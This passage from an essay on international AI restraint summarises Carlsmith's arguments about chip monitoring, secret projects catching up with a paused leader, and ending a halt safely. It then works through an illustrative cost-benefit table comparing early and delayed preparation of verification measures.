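He thinks a large international coalition that monitored chips could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophic AI for at least a few years. Secret research on training methods makes preventing it for decades much harder. Using the older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, he calculates that a secret project with 10% of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the same projects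 would take one year and two years.

Secret research could also undermine trust. Even if governments could count each other's chips, each might keep improving its methods for fear that the other was doing the same. That would limit how long the agreement could last and give both less reason to sign it.

Ending a halt safely is also difficult. To approve a new American model, international inspectors might have to examine the developer's most valuable secrets, and the United States would fear that Chinese inspectors would pass them on. Any secret projects could then use the information to progress faster. A complete ban with no approval process would avoid this, but Carlsmith thinks governments would be less likely to accept one and that it would waste time researchers could spend making AI safe. He prefers restraint with standards that apply at every new level of capability, but accepts that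 relaxing the standards might make sense if unapproved projects were catching up.

Concentration of power worries him most in plans where one country or coalition uses military dominance to impose restraint on everyone else. He also thinks advocates sometimes ask for too much certainty before development resumes. If they demanded something close to proof of safety, the world might go on facing pandemics and nuclear war without help from advanced AI, even after the remaining risk from AI had become smaller. He thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that restraint would be too imperfect to prevent it forever anyway.

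Carlsmith still thinks ambitious international restraint is worth serious effort, but his support depends on the evidence, which could come to show that the drawbacks of restraint outweigh its benefits even if AI still posed a significant risk.

### Paying now or waiting: an illustrative comparison

This simple calculation uses invented numbers to compare the value of preparing early with the value of waiting. Suppose a government can pay 1 unit now for registers, sensors and trained inspectors, or wait five years and pay only if a halt proves necessary. The chance that it does is 5%. In that case, there is a 50% chance that governments attempt a halt, and a successful one would be worth 5,000 units. The attempt has a 30% chance of success if preparation starts now and a 20% chance if it is delayed.

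- Paying now is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 5,000 − 1 = 36.5 units.
- Waiting is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 5,000 − 0.05 = 24.95 units. The 0.05 is the 5% chance of having to pay 1 unit later.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Paying now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 24.95 | Pay now |
| Preparation costs five times as much | 32.5 | 24.75 | Pay now |
| The chance that a halt is needed is 1% | 6.5 | 4.99 | Pay now |
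| Late preparation works as well as early preparation | 36.5 | 37.45 | Wait |
| Early action causes a backlash that cuts the chance of an attempt to 30% | 21.5 | 24.95 | Wait |

People argue most about the cost of preparation and the probability of danger, but only a large change in either would reverse the conclusion that early preparation is worthwhile. The cost would have to rise more than twelvefold, or the chance that a halt is needed would have to fall below about 0.4%. The conclusion also reverses if early preparation raises a halt's chance of working by less than about one percentage point, or if backlash reduces the chance of an attempt from 50% to below about 35%.

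The risk of a needless halt can also make waiting the better choice. Suppose governments would attempt a halt in 2% of the cases where none is needed, and early preparation raised its chance of success by ten percentage points. Waiting would then be better if a needless halt did more than about 6,000 units of harm, which is more than the value of a necessary one.

Waiting will reduce the effectiveness of some measures more than others. Governments could probably introduce whistleblower channels almost as well in five years, but sensors that take years to develop would not be ready if work on them began only after an emergency. The risk of backlash also varies, since a research grant for engineers will attract less opposition than compulsory registration. On these numbers, the case for acting now is strongest for slow, inconspicuous work such as developing verification equipment, which Winter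 and Bullock's radical optionality leaves out.
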